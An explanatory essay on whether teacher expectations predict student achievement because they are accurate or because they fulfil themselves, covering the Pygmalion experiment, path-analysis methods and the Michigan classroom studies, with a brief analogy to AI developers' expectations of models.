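# Do Teacher Expectations Predict Student Achievement Because They Are Accurate? The Classroom Evidence and What It Implies for AI Developers

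## In what ways can a teacher's expectation be confirmed?

A teacher expectation is a teacher's belief about how able a student is now or how well the student will do later. Researchers usually measure it by asking teachers to rate their students early in the school year. Students whom teachers rate highly in autumn tend to do well by the following summer, and psychologists have argued for more than half a century about why. In *Teacher Expectations* (2007), Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University, writes that social psychologists have stressed the power of expectations to bring about what teachers expect, while educational psychologists have stressed how well teachers know their students. He thinks the educational psychologists are mostly right. In his *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), he extends this view to people in general, arguing that their expectations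 of one another match what happens mainly because the expectations are accurate, and only to a smaller degree because they influence what happens.

A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, where developers may expect a new model to behave much as earlier models did. Developers also influence how the model turns out, so they can't judge how much they knew from a correct prediction alone.

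Suppose a sixth-grade teacher decides in October that her student Nora will do well in mathematics, and in June Nora has one of the best marks in the class. The teacher was right, but her prediction could have come true for quite different reasons.

A teacher may expect Nora to do well because he has read her file, which shows high marks and test scores, and has watched her work. If she would have done just as well under a teacher who had no opinion of her, the expectation was accurate. Jussim defines accuracy as agreement between a teacher's belief and the student's performance, provided that the belief did not cause the performance. Without that condition, every expectation that came true would count as accurate, even if it had caused the result.

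Or perhaps Nora was an average student, and the teacher took her for a strong one because her older sister had been. The teacher gave her harder problems and more encouragement, Nora learned more mathematics than she otherwise would have, and by June she was a strong student. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jussim describes two ways it can happen: students may learn more because they get more demanding material and help with it, and they may also try harder because the teacher treats them warmly and holds them to a high standard.

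In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) argued that a self-fulfilling prophecy differs from an accurate prediction because it is false at first. People act on "a false definition of the situation", and their actions make it true. Merton's main example is an imaginary bank in 1932, sound and well run, whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton was most troubled that anyone who believed the rumour could then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along.

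Merton thought white trade unionists of his day had made this mistake. They kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes, and the workers they shut out of jobs had little choice but to take strikebreaking work. As evidence that the exclusion came first, he pointed out that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers. Nobody could have learned this by counting strikebreakers without also changing how unions treated Black workers and seeing what followed.

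Merton's condition excludes one kind of influence. A teacher may be right that a student is strong and, by treating her as strong, help her stay that way. Researchers call this a sustaining effect. It is not a self-fulfilling prophecy because the belief was true from the start, even though the belief affected her achievement.

Nora's teacher could also appear to be right in June because of biased marking. Nora may have been average in both October and June, while the teacher, convinced of her talent, read her half-finished solutions generously and gave her a high mark. In what Jussim calls perceptual bias, the expectation changes how the teacher judges the work but not the work itself. A test set and marked by somebody else would expose the bias, but the teacher's own marks would not. Those marks can also reflect a self-fulfilling prophecy and a bias at once, if the expectation leads Nora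 to learn a little more and the teacher overestimates her improvement.

### The Pygmalion experiment

The study that made teacher expectations famous grew out of research on rats. Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist at Harvard, had found that rats performed better when experimenters believed the animals had been bred to learn quickly than when they believed the opposite. According to *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015), he speculated in an article that children might likewise become brighter when their teachers expected it. Lenore Jacobson, the principal of Spruce School in South San Francisco, read the article and wrote to offer her help.

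*Teachers’ Expectancies* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1966) was the first short report of an experiment in which every child in a school took an intelligence test that the teachers had probably never seen. The researchers gave the test a false name and said it could identify children on the verge of an intellectual spurt. They then ignored the results and used a table of random numbers to choose about 20% of the children in each of 18 classrooms. The only intervention was to give each teacher the names of the chosen children in his or her class and say that these children would show unusual gains during the year. The children took the same test again about eight months later.

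Rosenthal and Jacobson published the fuller account two years later in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), which uses the pseudonym "Oak School" for the school. The table shows the average rise in IQ in each grade for the chosen children, who came to be known as "bloomers", and for everyone else.

| Grade | Bloomers: number | Bloomers: gain | Other children: number | Other children: gain | Difference |
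|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 48 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 47 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 40 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 49 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 26 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 45 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| Whole school | 65 | 12.2 | 255 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

Across the school, the bloomers gained about four points more than their schoolmates, a gap that chance would produce roughly twice in a hundred tries. Nearly all of it came from the two youngest grades, where 47% of the bloomers gained 20 points or more, against 19% of the others. The gap also came mostly from the reasoning half of the test, which used abstract drawings. The bloomers were seven points ahead on those items and two points ahead on the verbal items, and the two-point lead could easily have been luck.

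If the effect is real, it is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because the teachers' information was false, or at least worthless, and the children then moved towards it. Perceptual bias is hard to rule out. The researchers scored the tests themselves, so generous marking was not the problem, but the teachers had supervised the retest. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, reports that the psychologist Robert Thorndike suspected them of coaching the bloomers. Rosenthal and Jacobson had anticipated this concern and had a school administrator from outside, who did not know which children were which, test three of the classes again. Her results showed, if anything, a larger advantage for the bloomers. This was a fair check, but it covered only three of the 18 classes. The researchers had no such check for another finding, that teachers at the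 end of the year rated the bloomers as happier, better adjusted and more curious than other children, so the children may have changed, or the teachers may have seen what the researchers had told them to look for.

The result reached the public quickly. The New York Times put Rosenthal on its front page, and Time's *Teachers Blooming by Deception* reported that the children's abilities had shown "dramatic improvement".

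Specialists were much less impressed. Richard Snow, an educational psychologist at Stanford who had obtained the original data, criticized the test in his review *Unfinished Pygmalion* (1969). Its publisher had no norms for IQs below 60, yet the average first-grader at Oak School had started with a reasoning IQ of 58. Taken at face value, that score would mean that the average child in an ordinary first grade had severe learning difficulties. Snow thought it more likely that the test did not work at that age and that many of the children had been guessing. One child had a reasoning IQ of 17 at the start and scores of 148, 110 and 112 on three later occasions. The reasoning scores of the youngest children supplied most of the effect, so the strongest evidence for the prophecy came from the study's least reliable measurements. Snow concluded that the experiment had "not come close to providing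 adequate demonstration of the phenomenon".

Jussim makes the same complaint more sharply, listing five bloomers whose scores went from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. He reports that the difference between bloomers and other children disappears when those five are excluded.

Removing five enormous gains from the bloomers alone is bound to shrink their lead, so it cannot prove that the true effect was zero. A fair test would apply the same rule to both groups. Random selection gives some protection against a bad test, which should produce absurd scores among bloomers and non-bloomers alike, and with enough children these would even out. But there were too few children for that. The first grade had seven bloomers, and in a group of seven a single child who goes from 17 to 110 adds 13 points to the average. The five scores do show that nobody can estimate the size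 of the effect from these data with any confidence.

Two further facts count against a dramatic reading. Snow pointed out that the teachers could not remember the names on their lists and said they had barely glanced at them, so it is hard to see how the lists could have affected a year of teaching. Rosenthal and Jacobson themselves reported, in a footnote, early results from a repeat of the study in two middle-class schools in the Midwest. Bloomers there had no advantage in total IQ. In reasoning, the girls at Oak School had benefited and the boys had not, but in the Midwestern schools the pattern was reversed.

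The two sides disagreed less than the heated controversy suggested. In the chapter *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim observes that the effect of teacher expectations on IQ is zero if the critics are right and very small if the advocates are. For school achievement, rather than IQ, later experiments did establish that self-fulfilling prophecies occur.

### Why planted expectations could not settle the question

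Even a flawless Pygmalion experiment could not show whether Nora's teacher had good grounds for the expectation. Rosenthal and Jacobson drew their names from a table of random numbers so that the label would be unrelated to what the children could already do. When a random label goes with a later gain, and the groups are large enough to rule out luck, the label must have contributed to the gain. But a random label gives teachers no real evidence about a child, so the experiment cannot show how good teachers' information usually is.

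Teachers normally base their expectations on last year's marks, test results and weeks of classwork, not on false information from researchers. If the marks, tests and classwork are good evidence, most expectations will be roughly correct, leaving little false belief to become self-fulfilling. An experiment can therefore show that false expectations can change students, but not how often teachers hold false expectations or how inaccurate those expectations are. Teachers may also reject what researchers tell them, and Raudenbush found that planting expectations works poorly once teachers know their students.

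Some researchers therefore stopped planting expectations. In a naturalistic study, they ask teachers early in the year what they think of their students, then collect the students' results at the end of the year. Jussim, Jacquelynne Eccles and others did this with classrooms in Michigan. These expectations are the teachers' own, so they can be accurate, but without random assignment it is harder to tell whether they affect the results. When teachers' ratings in October match results in June, the timing shows that the results did not cause the ratings, but not that the ratings caused the results, since Nora's ability in September could have produced both. Researchers have to separate these possibilities statistically, and they rely mainly on two quantities.

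### Correlations and standardized weights

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements go together across a group of people. At 1, anyone who knows a student's rating can work out their June score exactly. At 0, the rating doesn't help predict the score. A negative correlation means that higher ratings go with lower scores.

Correlations between 0 and 1 are easiest to interpret using the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. In many sets of scores, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If October ratings and June scores correlated at .60, for example, students rated one standard deviation above average in October would score, on average, .60 of a standard deviation above average in June.

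On this scale, the advantage of the Oak School bloomers is a correlation of about .15 between having the label and gaining IQ points. With a correlation of that size, if half the children in a school had the label, about 56 of every 100 labelled children would be in the upper half of the gains, compared with 44 of every 100 others. That is a real difference if it holds up, but a teacher could easily miss it.

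A correlation is silent about causes. To get closer to them, researchers compare like with like. They could in principle sort students into groups with identical marks and test scores from the year before, and ask whether, inside each group, the students with higher ratings still do better in June. Few schools have enough students for that, so researchers use regression, which does the comparison by arithmetic. They look for the equation that best predicts June scores from everything at once:

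June score = *a* × last year's marks + *b* × last year's test score + *c* × teacher's rating

When every measurement is in standard deviations, *c* is the standardized regression weight of the expectation, also called its path coefficient. If *c* is .10 and two students have the same marks and the same earlier test score, the one the teacher rates a standard deviation higher will score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher in June.

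If a correlation of .60 dropped to a weight of .10, the teacher's rating would mostly reflect information already in the school's records. The remaining .10 would include any effect of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but also anything useful the teacher knew that the records left out. For example, she might have noticed that Nora does mathematics puzzles for fun, which no record mentions and which would have helped Nora in June whatever her teacher believed.

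## How do researchers split a correlation into accuracy and influence?

Researchers need the teachers' ratings, the end-of-year results and a measure of each student's earlier achievement, usually last year's test scores and marks. According to Jussim, most naturalistic studies also record demographics, such as sex, race and family income. Some add motivation and self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject).

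Collecting teachers' ratings in October is a compromise. By then most teachers have formed opinions of their students, but those opinions have had little time to affect them. In the first week of term, teachers know little about their students beyond what is in the files. By March they have had six months with the class, and if their opinions have changed how much the students learn, the ratings will partly reflect the teachers' own influence.

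Researchers then compare the raw correlation between the October rating and the June result with the path coefficient, which is the rating's weight in a regression that includes the controls. They interpret the drop between the two as accuracy and the path coefficient as the expectation's influence. The accuracy share is the drop divided by the raw correlation.

This subtraction counts everything the controls explain as accuracy, so researchers who choose controls are partly deciding what teachers may legitimately take into account. Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom* that many researchers accept only a student's current achievement as a sound basis for an expectation. Gentrup and colleagues also accept general cognitive ability and motivation, since both help students learn, but not gender or social background. Suppose a teacher expects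 less of a boy because his parents are poor, and poor children at the school do learn less that year. If researchers control for family income, this part of the correlation counts as accuracy, although many people would call it stereotyping.

### The equation behind the split

With one control, the whole method fits in a line. Let E be the teacher's expectation, P the student's prior achievement and Y the student's later achievement. Then

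r(E,Y) = b(E) + b(P) × r(E,P)

The raw correlation between teacher expectations (E) and later achievement (Y) is r(E,Y) = b(E) + b(P) × r(E,P), where P is prior achievement, r is the correlation between two measurements, and b is a standardized regression weight. The first term, b(E), is the path coefficient of the expectation. The second term arises because teachers give higher ratings to students who have done well before, and those students tend to do well again.

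The equation follows from the way regression works. In the regression, each June score Y equals b(E) × E + b(P) × P + an error, with the weights chosen so that the errors are uncorrelated with both E and P. If every variable is measured in standard deviations from its average, we can multiply both sides by E and average over all students. The average of E × Y is then r(E,Y), the average of E × E is 1, the average of E × P is r(E,P), and the average of E × error is zero, which leaves r(E,Y) = b(E) + b(P) × r(E,P).

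Each added control adds a term to the sum. Under the general rule, which the psychologist David Kenny calls the "First Law" of path analysis, every cause in the model contributes its own weight multiplied by its correlation with the expectation. If researchers add motivation, M, they add the term b(M) × r(E,M), and the other weights change so that the total stays the same.

The equation holds for any set of numbers, so treating b(E) as an effect requires a further assumption. Kenny (2011), in *Path Analysis*, warns that regression is no longer suitable for estimating causes when the model omits something that affects both the supposed cause and the result, a problem he calls spuriousness. Prior achievement is the obvious example here, since it affects both the rating and the June score. Spurious correlation is a nuisance in most research, but here researchers want to measure it, because a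 correlation that arises when ratings follow prior achievement is what Jussim means by accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose a study finds these three correlations:

- r(E,P) = .70, between the October rating and prior achievement
- r(P,Y) = .75, between prior achievement and the June score
- r(E,Y) = .60, between the October rating and the June score

There are two unknown weights, so the calculation needs two equations. The same reasoning that gave the equation for E also gives one for P:

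.60 = b(E) + .70 × b(P)

.75 = b(P) + .70 × b(E)

Multiplying the equation for P by .70 gives .525 = .70 × b(P) + .49 × b(E). Subtracting this from the equation for E leaves .075 = .51 × b(E), so b(E) = .147. Putting that back into the equation for P gives b(P) = .647.

The raw correlation of .60 therefore splits into .147 for the expectation and .647 × .70 = .453 for prior achievement. The accuracy share is .453 divided by .60, or about 75%.

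If the June test has a standard deviation of 15 points, students whose October ratings are one standard deviation higher score 9 points more on average. But they also started the year well ahead, which accounts for 6.8 of those points. If Nora and a classmate have identical records and the teacher rates Nora one standard deviation higher, the equation predicts that she will score only 2.2 points higher. The method can attribute at most those 2.2 points to the teacher's belief.

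The result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs because it depends mostly on a small difference, the .075 between the raw correlation (.60) and the correlation that prior achievement would produce by itself (.70 × .75 = .525). If prior achievement correlated with June scores at .80 instead of .75, the path coefficient would fall to .078 and the accuracy share would rise to 87%. At .70, the coefficient would be .216 and the share 64%. A slightly better or worse test of prior achievement can shift the correlation this much, and this is one of several ways the split can be wrong.

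### What happens when researchers add controls

Fischbach, Baudson and colleagues (2013), in *Do teacher judgments of student intelligence predict life outcomes?*, used the same kind of model over 40 years rather than from October to June. Teachers in Luxembourg judged the intelligence of 731 students at age 12, and the students took intelligence tests at 12 and again at 52.

Their simplest model controlled only for childhood IQ, which correlated with the teachers' judgments at .51. In predicting IQ at age 52, the teachers' judgments had a weight of .16 and childhood IQ a weight of .67. The equation gives a raw correlation of .16 + .67 × .51, or about .50, of which accuracy accounts for 68%.

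Fischbach and colleagues then added the students' school grades, gender, nationality and parents' social position to the model. The weight of the teacher's judgment fell from .16 to .05, which raises the accuracy share to about 90%, even though the students and the judgments were the same. Teachers apparently based their judgments of intelligence largely on schoolwork, since grades predicted those judgments much better than IQ scores did (a weight of .72 against .15). Leaving grades out of the model had made the predictive power they added beyond IQ look like possible influence.

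Grades are an awkward control because, as Fischbach and colleagues point out, they are themselves teachers' judgments. If the teacher who rates a student also gave the earlier grades, those grades may already reflect some of that teacher's influence, and controlling for them would hide it. I would therefore not read 90% as the true figure and 68% as a mistake.

Researchers also disagree about what to call the remainder. Jussim's 2007 summary attributes all of it to self-fulfilling prophecies. Fischbach and colleagues call it only a potential effect, because teachers may have noticed real differences between students that an intelligence test misses. They treat the coefficients from their simplest model as upper bounds, which seems to me the safer reading.

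### Accuracy about the present and about the future

Jussim distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Impression accuracy is how well an expectation matches what the student is like now. Predictive accuracy is how well an expectation predicts later achievement without causing it.

In the worked example, impression accuracy is the correlation of .70 between the rating and prior achievement. Predictive accuracy is the raw correlation minus the path coefficient, or .453. It equals impression accuracy multiplied by .647, the weight of prior achievement in predicting June scores. In this model, teachers don't need special insight into who will improve to predict well, because they know how their students are doing now and students tend to keep the same rank in achievement.

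A teacher could therefore have excellent impression accuracy and still predict badly. If students' achievement rankings changed a lot during the year, so that prior achievement had a weight of only .30, the same impression accuracy of .70 would give a predictive accuracy of .21.

Impression accuracy is fairly high. Fischbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller, who pooled 75 studies and found an average correlation of .63 between teachers' judgments and students' standardized test scores. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance, a measure of spread, that two measurements share, which here is about 40%. The other 60% or so of the variation in teachers' judgments is unrelated to the test scores.

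An accuracy share of 75% means that three quarters of the correlation between ratings and results comes from what the ratings have in common with prior achievement. It doesn't mean that teachers judged three quarters of their students correctly. In the worked example, prior achievement accounts for only 49% of the variation in ratings, and among students with identical records the ratings still have a standard deviation of about .71. But these differences barely predict June results. A student whose rating is higher than the record would suggest by that amount scores only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, or 1.6 points on the imaginary test.

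### Grades, tests and perceptual bias

So far the June result has been a test score. If researchers use the teacher's own grades instead, the path coefficient may also include perceptual bias. Researchers can check for this by running the analysis once for grades and once for a standardized test that the teacher doesn't mark, keeping the students, expectations and controls the same.

If a teacher's expectation changes how much students learn, it should show up in both their test scores and their grades, but only in their grades if it just changes how the teacher sees their work. If the path coefficient were .15 for test scores and .30 for grades, a researcher would read the first .15 as self-fulfilling prophecy and the extra .15 for grades as bias.

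According to Jussim, naturalistic studies have consistently found that expectations predict grades more strongly than they predict standardized test scores, even with prior grades, achievement and demographics held fixed. He estimates that self-fulfilling prophecy and bias together often account for about half of the correlation between early expectations and later grades, and accuracy for the other half. The invented coefficients above would give the same split if the raw correlation with grades were .60, since .30 is half of .60.

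The comparison works best when grades and tests measure the same learning, but they only partly do. Grades also include credit for homework, effort and class participation. A teacher who correctly foresees in October that Nora will hand in every assignment will predict her grade better than her test score, without any bias. The gap between the two coefficients is good evidence that grades and tests differ, but it probably overstates the bias.

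When researchers estimate what share of the correlation between teacher expectations and student achievement comes from accuracy, an estimate based on grades measures something different from one based on test scores. A summary that mixes the two will make teachers look either more biased or more accurate than they are.

### Jussim's summary figures

Jussim reports raw correlations of .4 to .8 between teacher expectations and later achievement. The path coefficients are much smaller. In a chapter that tabulates every quantitative naturalistic study he knew of, he reports effects from 0 to .4, most of them between .10 and .20. The simple average is .17, but giving larger studies more weight lowers it to .07, because they tended to find smaller effects.

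In his 2007 entry, Jussim says accuracy accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the reason expectations predict achievement, while elsewhere he gives 60 to 70%. Jussim and Harber (2005) had been more cautious in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, concluding that accuracy "may" explain more of the link with achievement than self-fulfilling prophecies do. Their abstract gives no percentage.

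The two percentage ranges are close enough that the difference hardly matters. A bigger problem is that combining his ranges for the correlations and the effects gives a much wider spread of accuracy shares. The table shows the share for each combination.

| Raw correlation | Path coefficient .10 | Path coefficient .15 | Path coefficient .20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| .5 | 80% | 70% | 60% |
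| .6 | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| .7 | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| .8 | 88% | 81% | 75% |

Accuracy's share of the correlation runs from 50%, where a weak correlation meets a large effect, to almost 90%, where a strong correlation meets a small one. The extremes may be rare, since Jussim gives the two ranges separately and doesn't say which correlations go with which effects. But the ranges alone don't establish 60 to 70%, or two thirds to three quarters, as the answer, though those figures fit the middle of the table. For example, a raw correlation of .5 gives 70% with an effect of .15 and 60% with an effect of .20.

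Accuracy accounts for at least half of the correlation in every case in the table, so Jussim's main claim doesn't depend on the exact percentage. The claim would fail only where the path coefficient was more than half the raw correlation. The few effects near .4, at the top of his range, would exceed half unless the raw correlation was close to .8.

The table also shows why the share is a poor guide to how much expectations matter to students. With a path coefficient of .15, accuracy accounts for 63% of a raw correlation of .4 and 81% of a raw correlation of .8. In both cases, a student whom the teacher overrates by one standard deviation gains 2.25 points on the imaginary test, if the coefficient is a real effect.

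## What did the Michigan classroom studies find?

The data came from a project led by Jacquelynne Eccles, a developmental psychologist at the University of Michigan. She was studying how changes at school and at home affect children's beliefs and motivation around the age of 12, when many American children moved from a small elementary school to a larger junior high, rather than studying teacher expectations. *Self-Concepts, Domain Values, and Self-Esteem* (Eccles, Wigfield and colleagues, 1989) describes how her group followed students through that move, from the autumn of sixth grade to the spring of seventh. The students came from 12 school districts in low- to middle-income communities, all within 50 miles of a large Midwestern city. Almost 90% of the students in those districts were white.

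Jussim used the data to study a different question. A record on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes his plan to reanalyse data on more than 3,000 students and 200 teachers in sixth- and seventh-grade mathematics classes. The grade levels and the 12 districts, which the record places in southeastern Michigan, match those in Eccles's project.

Jussim used data from questionnaires that Eccles's group had designed to study motivation, so he could control for what students thought of their own ability and how much they cared about mathematics. Many studies of teacher expectations leave out these controls.

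### Who took part and what they answered

In the first year, 95% of the eligible sixth-grade teachers took part, with 143 classrooms. In the second year, every eligible junior high teacher took part, and the students were spread across 171 seventh-grade classrooms. These high rates matter in a study of accuracy because teachers who doubted their own judgment might otherwise have stayed out, leaving a sample of confident teachers. Student participation was lower, at 79% of eligible sixth-graders. Of those who took part, 11% dropped out between the two years, mostly because they moved away, which left about 70% of the eligible students in both years.

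Field staff gave the students questionnaires during mathematics lessons on two consecutive days every autumn and spring. The questions covered how good the students thought they were at mathematics, English, sports and social life, and how much each of these mattered to them. Early in the school year, teachers also rated each student's talent, effort and performance in mathematics. The expectation studies combined these ratings with the students' answers and their earlier grades and test scores.

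Performance is the easiest of these three ratings to check. If a teacher says in October that Nora is performing well, her quizzes and homework already show it. Talent is a guess about what lies behind the performance, and no record contains it. Effort is partly visible, but a student who finishes quickly and stares out of the window may look lazier than one who is struggling. If teachers make errors, they should make them in rating talent and effort.

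Eccles and colleagues had used the teachers' ratings to study how accurately children judged their own ability, defining accuracy as agreement with the teacher's rating. Jussim instead asked how accurate the teachers were. Neither choice is wrong, but agreement between a child and a teacher can't by itself show which of them is right, or whether one has persuaded the other. To find that out, the researchers needed both earlier and later grades and test scores.

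Teachers may also be less accurate in other subjects than the Michigan studies found them to be in mathematics. Eccles and colleagues point out that feedback in mathematics is more concrete than in English and more clearly tied to specific standards. A sixth-grade teacher who has marked four weeks of fractions knows which students can add them, but her expectations have more room to influence how she judges four weeks of essays.

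### What did the teachers' ratings follow?

In a 1996 chapter, *Social Perception, Social Stereotypes, and Teacher Expectations*, Jussim, Eccles and the social psychologist Stephanie Madon reviewed the research on what teachers base their expectations on. Teachers' ratings mainly followed students' earlier grades and test scores, but also their motivation and self-concept.

Researchers could predict the teachers' ratings from this background information with multiple correlations of about .6 to .8. A multiple correlation is the correlation between the actual ratings and a regression's best prediction from all the information. Squaring it shows that the students' backgrounds accounted for about 36% to 64% of the variation in the ratings.

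These figures are multiple correlations, so they aren't directly comparable to the average correlation of .63 between teachers' judgments and test scores in the review that Fischbach and colleagues cite. A multiple correlation uses several pieces of information and can't be lower than the correlation with the best of them alone. Although the Michigan figures are higher, the teachers there may have been no better at judging students than teachers elsewhere.

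Some of the remaining 36% to 64% of the variation is error, such as a teacher confusing two quiet boys. Some is noise, since a teacher asked again a week later would not give every student the same rating. And some is real knowledge that the researchers' measures missed. A self-fulfilling prophecy has to start from the errors, so the multiple correlation limits how much false belief there could be. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the part that background information can't predict has a standard deviation of .60 when the correlation is .8, and .80 when it is .6. This limit is loose, so teachers could still have badly misjudged individual students.

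Correlations are also unaffected by any error that applies equally to every student. If every teacher in Michigan had rated every student one point too high, the multiple correlations would be the same. A teacher who underestimated her whole class could still rank the students correctly. Jussim evidently saw this as a separate problem, because the last phase of the Grantome plan was a study of teachers' expectations for whole classes.

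Teachers are less clearly accurate when they take motivation and self-concept into account. Imagine Nora and a classmate, Daniel, have the same grades and test scores, but Daniel is confident and often raises his hand. The teacher rates him higher. She may have noticed something that will help him learn, or she may have mistaken confidence for ability.

In the equation behind the split, a factor such as confidence adds to teachers' predictive accuracy only if it goes with later achievement. Suppose confidence correlates with teachers' ratings at .40. If confident students learn more, and confidence has a weight of .10 in predicting June scores, it adds .10 × .40, or .04, to the teachers' predictive accuracy. If confidence makes no difference to June scores, its weight is zero and it adds nothing, however closely the teachers follow it.

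Eccles and colleagues found that students' self-concept of their mathematical ability fell steadily over the two years, and that their rankings relative to one another shifted more than usual during the move to junior high. A seventh-grader's answers from the previous spring would therefore be a poor guide to her confidence with a new teacher. Answers from the same autumn would be more current, but by then she had already spent some weeks with the teacher whose influence the researchers wanted to measure.

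### Did teachers rely on sex, social class and race?

In regressions that also included achievement and motivation, the weights for students' demographic characteristics rarely exceeded .15. Similarly, Jussim wrote in a 2007 encyclopedia entry that, in the wider research, demographics usually have little or no effect on teachers' expectations once researchers account for real differences in achievement.

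A weight of .15 can reflect a sizable gap in ratings, depending on the relative sizes of the groups. When a characteristic divides students into two groups, the gap between otherwise similar students, in standard deviations of the ratings, is the weight divided by the standard deviation of the characteristic. If half the students are girls, that standard deviation is .50, so a weight of .15 means teachers rate girls and boys with the same records .30 of a standard deviation apart. If only 10% of students belong to a minority, the standard deviation is .30, and the same weight means a gap of half a standard deviation. Most of the Michigan weights were below .15, and some may have been close to zero. But in districts where nearly nine students in ten were white, a small weight for race is weaker evidence of equal treatment than a small weight for sex.

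Madon and colleagues (1998) looked most closely at these groups in *The Accuracy and Power of Sex, Social-Class, and Ethnic Stereotypes*, a study of nearly 2,000 seventh-graders and between 49 and 56 mathematics teachers. According to their abstract, teachers were mostly accurate about differences in achievement and motivation between girls and boys, between students of lower and higher social class, and between African American and white students. The teachers generally relied on students' personal characteristics, but occasionally on stereotypes.

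These are two separate findings, and neither is sufficient without the other. Suppose that poorer students at a school score .40 of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than richer ones. A teacher who judges each student accurately will rate the poorer students about .40 lower on average, without considering family income. But a teacher who knows only what her students' parents do for work could produce the same gap by rating every poorer student lower, even though she would misjudge many of them individually. The small demographic weights make this second case unlikely, because they show that students with similar records but different backgrounds usually received similar ratings.

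The comparison between African American and white students is based on the fewest children. If the seventh-graders resembled the districts they came from, only a little over 200 of the 2,000 were not white, and some of those would not have been African American. The finding may well be right, but it needs repeating in other places more than the others do.

Whether teachers' expectations look accurate also depends on how achievement is measured. If it is measured by last year's grades, and last year's teacher marked poor children harshly, this year's teacher will look accurate when she repeats the same mistake. Standardized tests reduce this problem because teachers don't mark them. They don't remove it, since a student whom earlier teachers taught less will also score lower.

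In experiments, researchers usually give teachers little or ambiguous information about an imaginary student and change only the student's sex or race. According to Jussim, teachers in these studies often expect more of one group than another. This needn't contradict the Michigan results, because a teacher who has read one paragraph about a student has little except the stereotype to go on, whereas a Michigan teacher in October had seen weeks of the student's work. If that explanation is correct, stereotypes should matter most in the first days of term, before the Michigan researchers collected their ratings.

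Diagnostic labels seem to be harder to dislodge than stereotypes. Jussim writes that diagnoses such as learning disability or ADHD often strongly influence what teachers expect, presumably because they carry scientific authority, and that schools mislabel large minorities of the students who have such a diagnosis. He is summarizing the general literature, not the Michigan classes, but his point means that expectations based on a student's record can still be wrong, because the record can include a wrong diagnosis.

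#### Girls and effort

The clearest exception was that teachers routinely believed girls tried harder than boys, although Jussim finds little evidence that they did. He suspects a halo effect, in which one good quality leads people to assume others. Girls are on average more cooperative and obedient in class, and teachers may mistake good behaviour for hard work.

This is plausible, but effort is the hardest of the three ratings to check, because there is no standardized test of it and the project relied on students' own written reports of their motivation. If boys exaggerate how hard they work, or girls play it down, the teachers could be right even though their ratings don't match the questionnaires. Still, the teachers had an obvious reason to be mistaken about effort and no such reason for most of their other ratings, which counts against them.

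The mistake could affect girls' grades if teachers give credit for effort. For example, teachers might rate girls' effort .30 of a standard deviation above that of equally hard-working boys, and the effort rating might have a weight of .20 in predicting grades. If all of that weight comes from the rating's influence on grades, girls' grades would be .30 × .20, or .06 of a standard deviation, too high. That is unfair, but much too small for a parent or head teacher to notice in a single class.

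### From ratings to results

Jussim's first test, a 1989 paper subtitled *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Perceptual Biases, and Accuracy*, followed 27 teachers and 429 students in sixth-grade mathematics. He treated the three explanations in the subtitle as compatible and looked for all of them in the same classrooms. He found modest evidence of self-fulfilling prophecies and biased grading, and concluded that the teachers' expectations predicted achievement mainly because they were accurate.

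Jussim and Eccles repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Teacher Expectations II* (1992), with 98 teachers and 1,731 students. According to the abstract, the path coefficients were lower than the raw correlations between teachers' ratings and later results, by about 80% for standardized test scores and 45 to 65% for grades.

On the usual reading, accuracy accounted for about four fifths of the connection between teachers' expectations and students' test scores, and roughly half of the connection between expectations and grades.

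The next table shows these percentages as path coefficients. The raw correlations in the first column are examples from the range Jussim reports for naturalistic studies in general, .4 to .8, and the other columns are calculated from these correlations and the percentages.

| Raw correlation | Test scores, 80% lower | Grades, 65% lower | Grades, 45% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | .08 | .14 | .22 |
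| .5 | .10 | .18 | .28 |
| .6 | .12 | .21 | .33 |
| .7 | .14 | .25 | .39 |
| .8 | .16 | .28 | .44 |

Nearly every coefficient for tests lies between .10 and .20, the range where Jussim says most studies of self-fulfilling prophecies fall. Many of the coefficients for grades are well above that range.

The same percentages look different when converted to shares of variation explained. If teachers' ratings have a raw correlation of .5 with test scores, and the controls predict the ratings with a multiple correlation of .7, adding the ratings to the controls explains only about an additional 0.5% of the variation in test scores. For grades, with the same two correlations and a path coefficient 55% below the raw correlation, the ratings would explain about an additional 2.6%.

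The 80% is also higher than the two thirds to three quarters in Jussim's 2007 summary, probably in part because the Michigan researchers could control for motivation and self-concept as well as grades and test scores. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the Michigan teachers were unusually perceptive.

#### How much weight should the larger study get?

The two studies agree, but the 1992 study is much better at measuring small effects. Suppose that the regression explains 60% of the variation in June scores and that the controls explain half the variation in teachers' ratings. With 429 students, a path coefficient must then reach about .08 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 1,731 students, .04 is enough. Both thresholds should be higher, because students who share a teacher are not independent of one another, and the 1,731 students had only 98 teachers.

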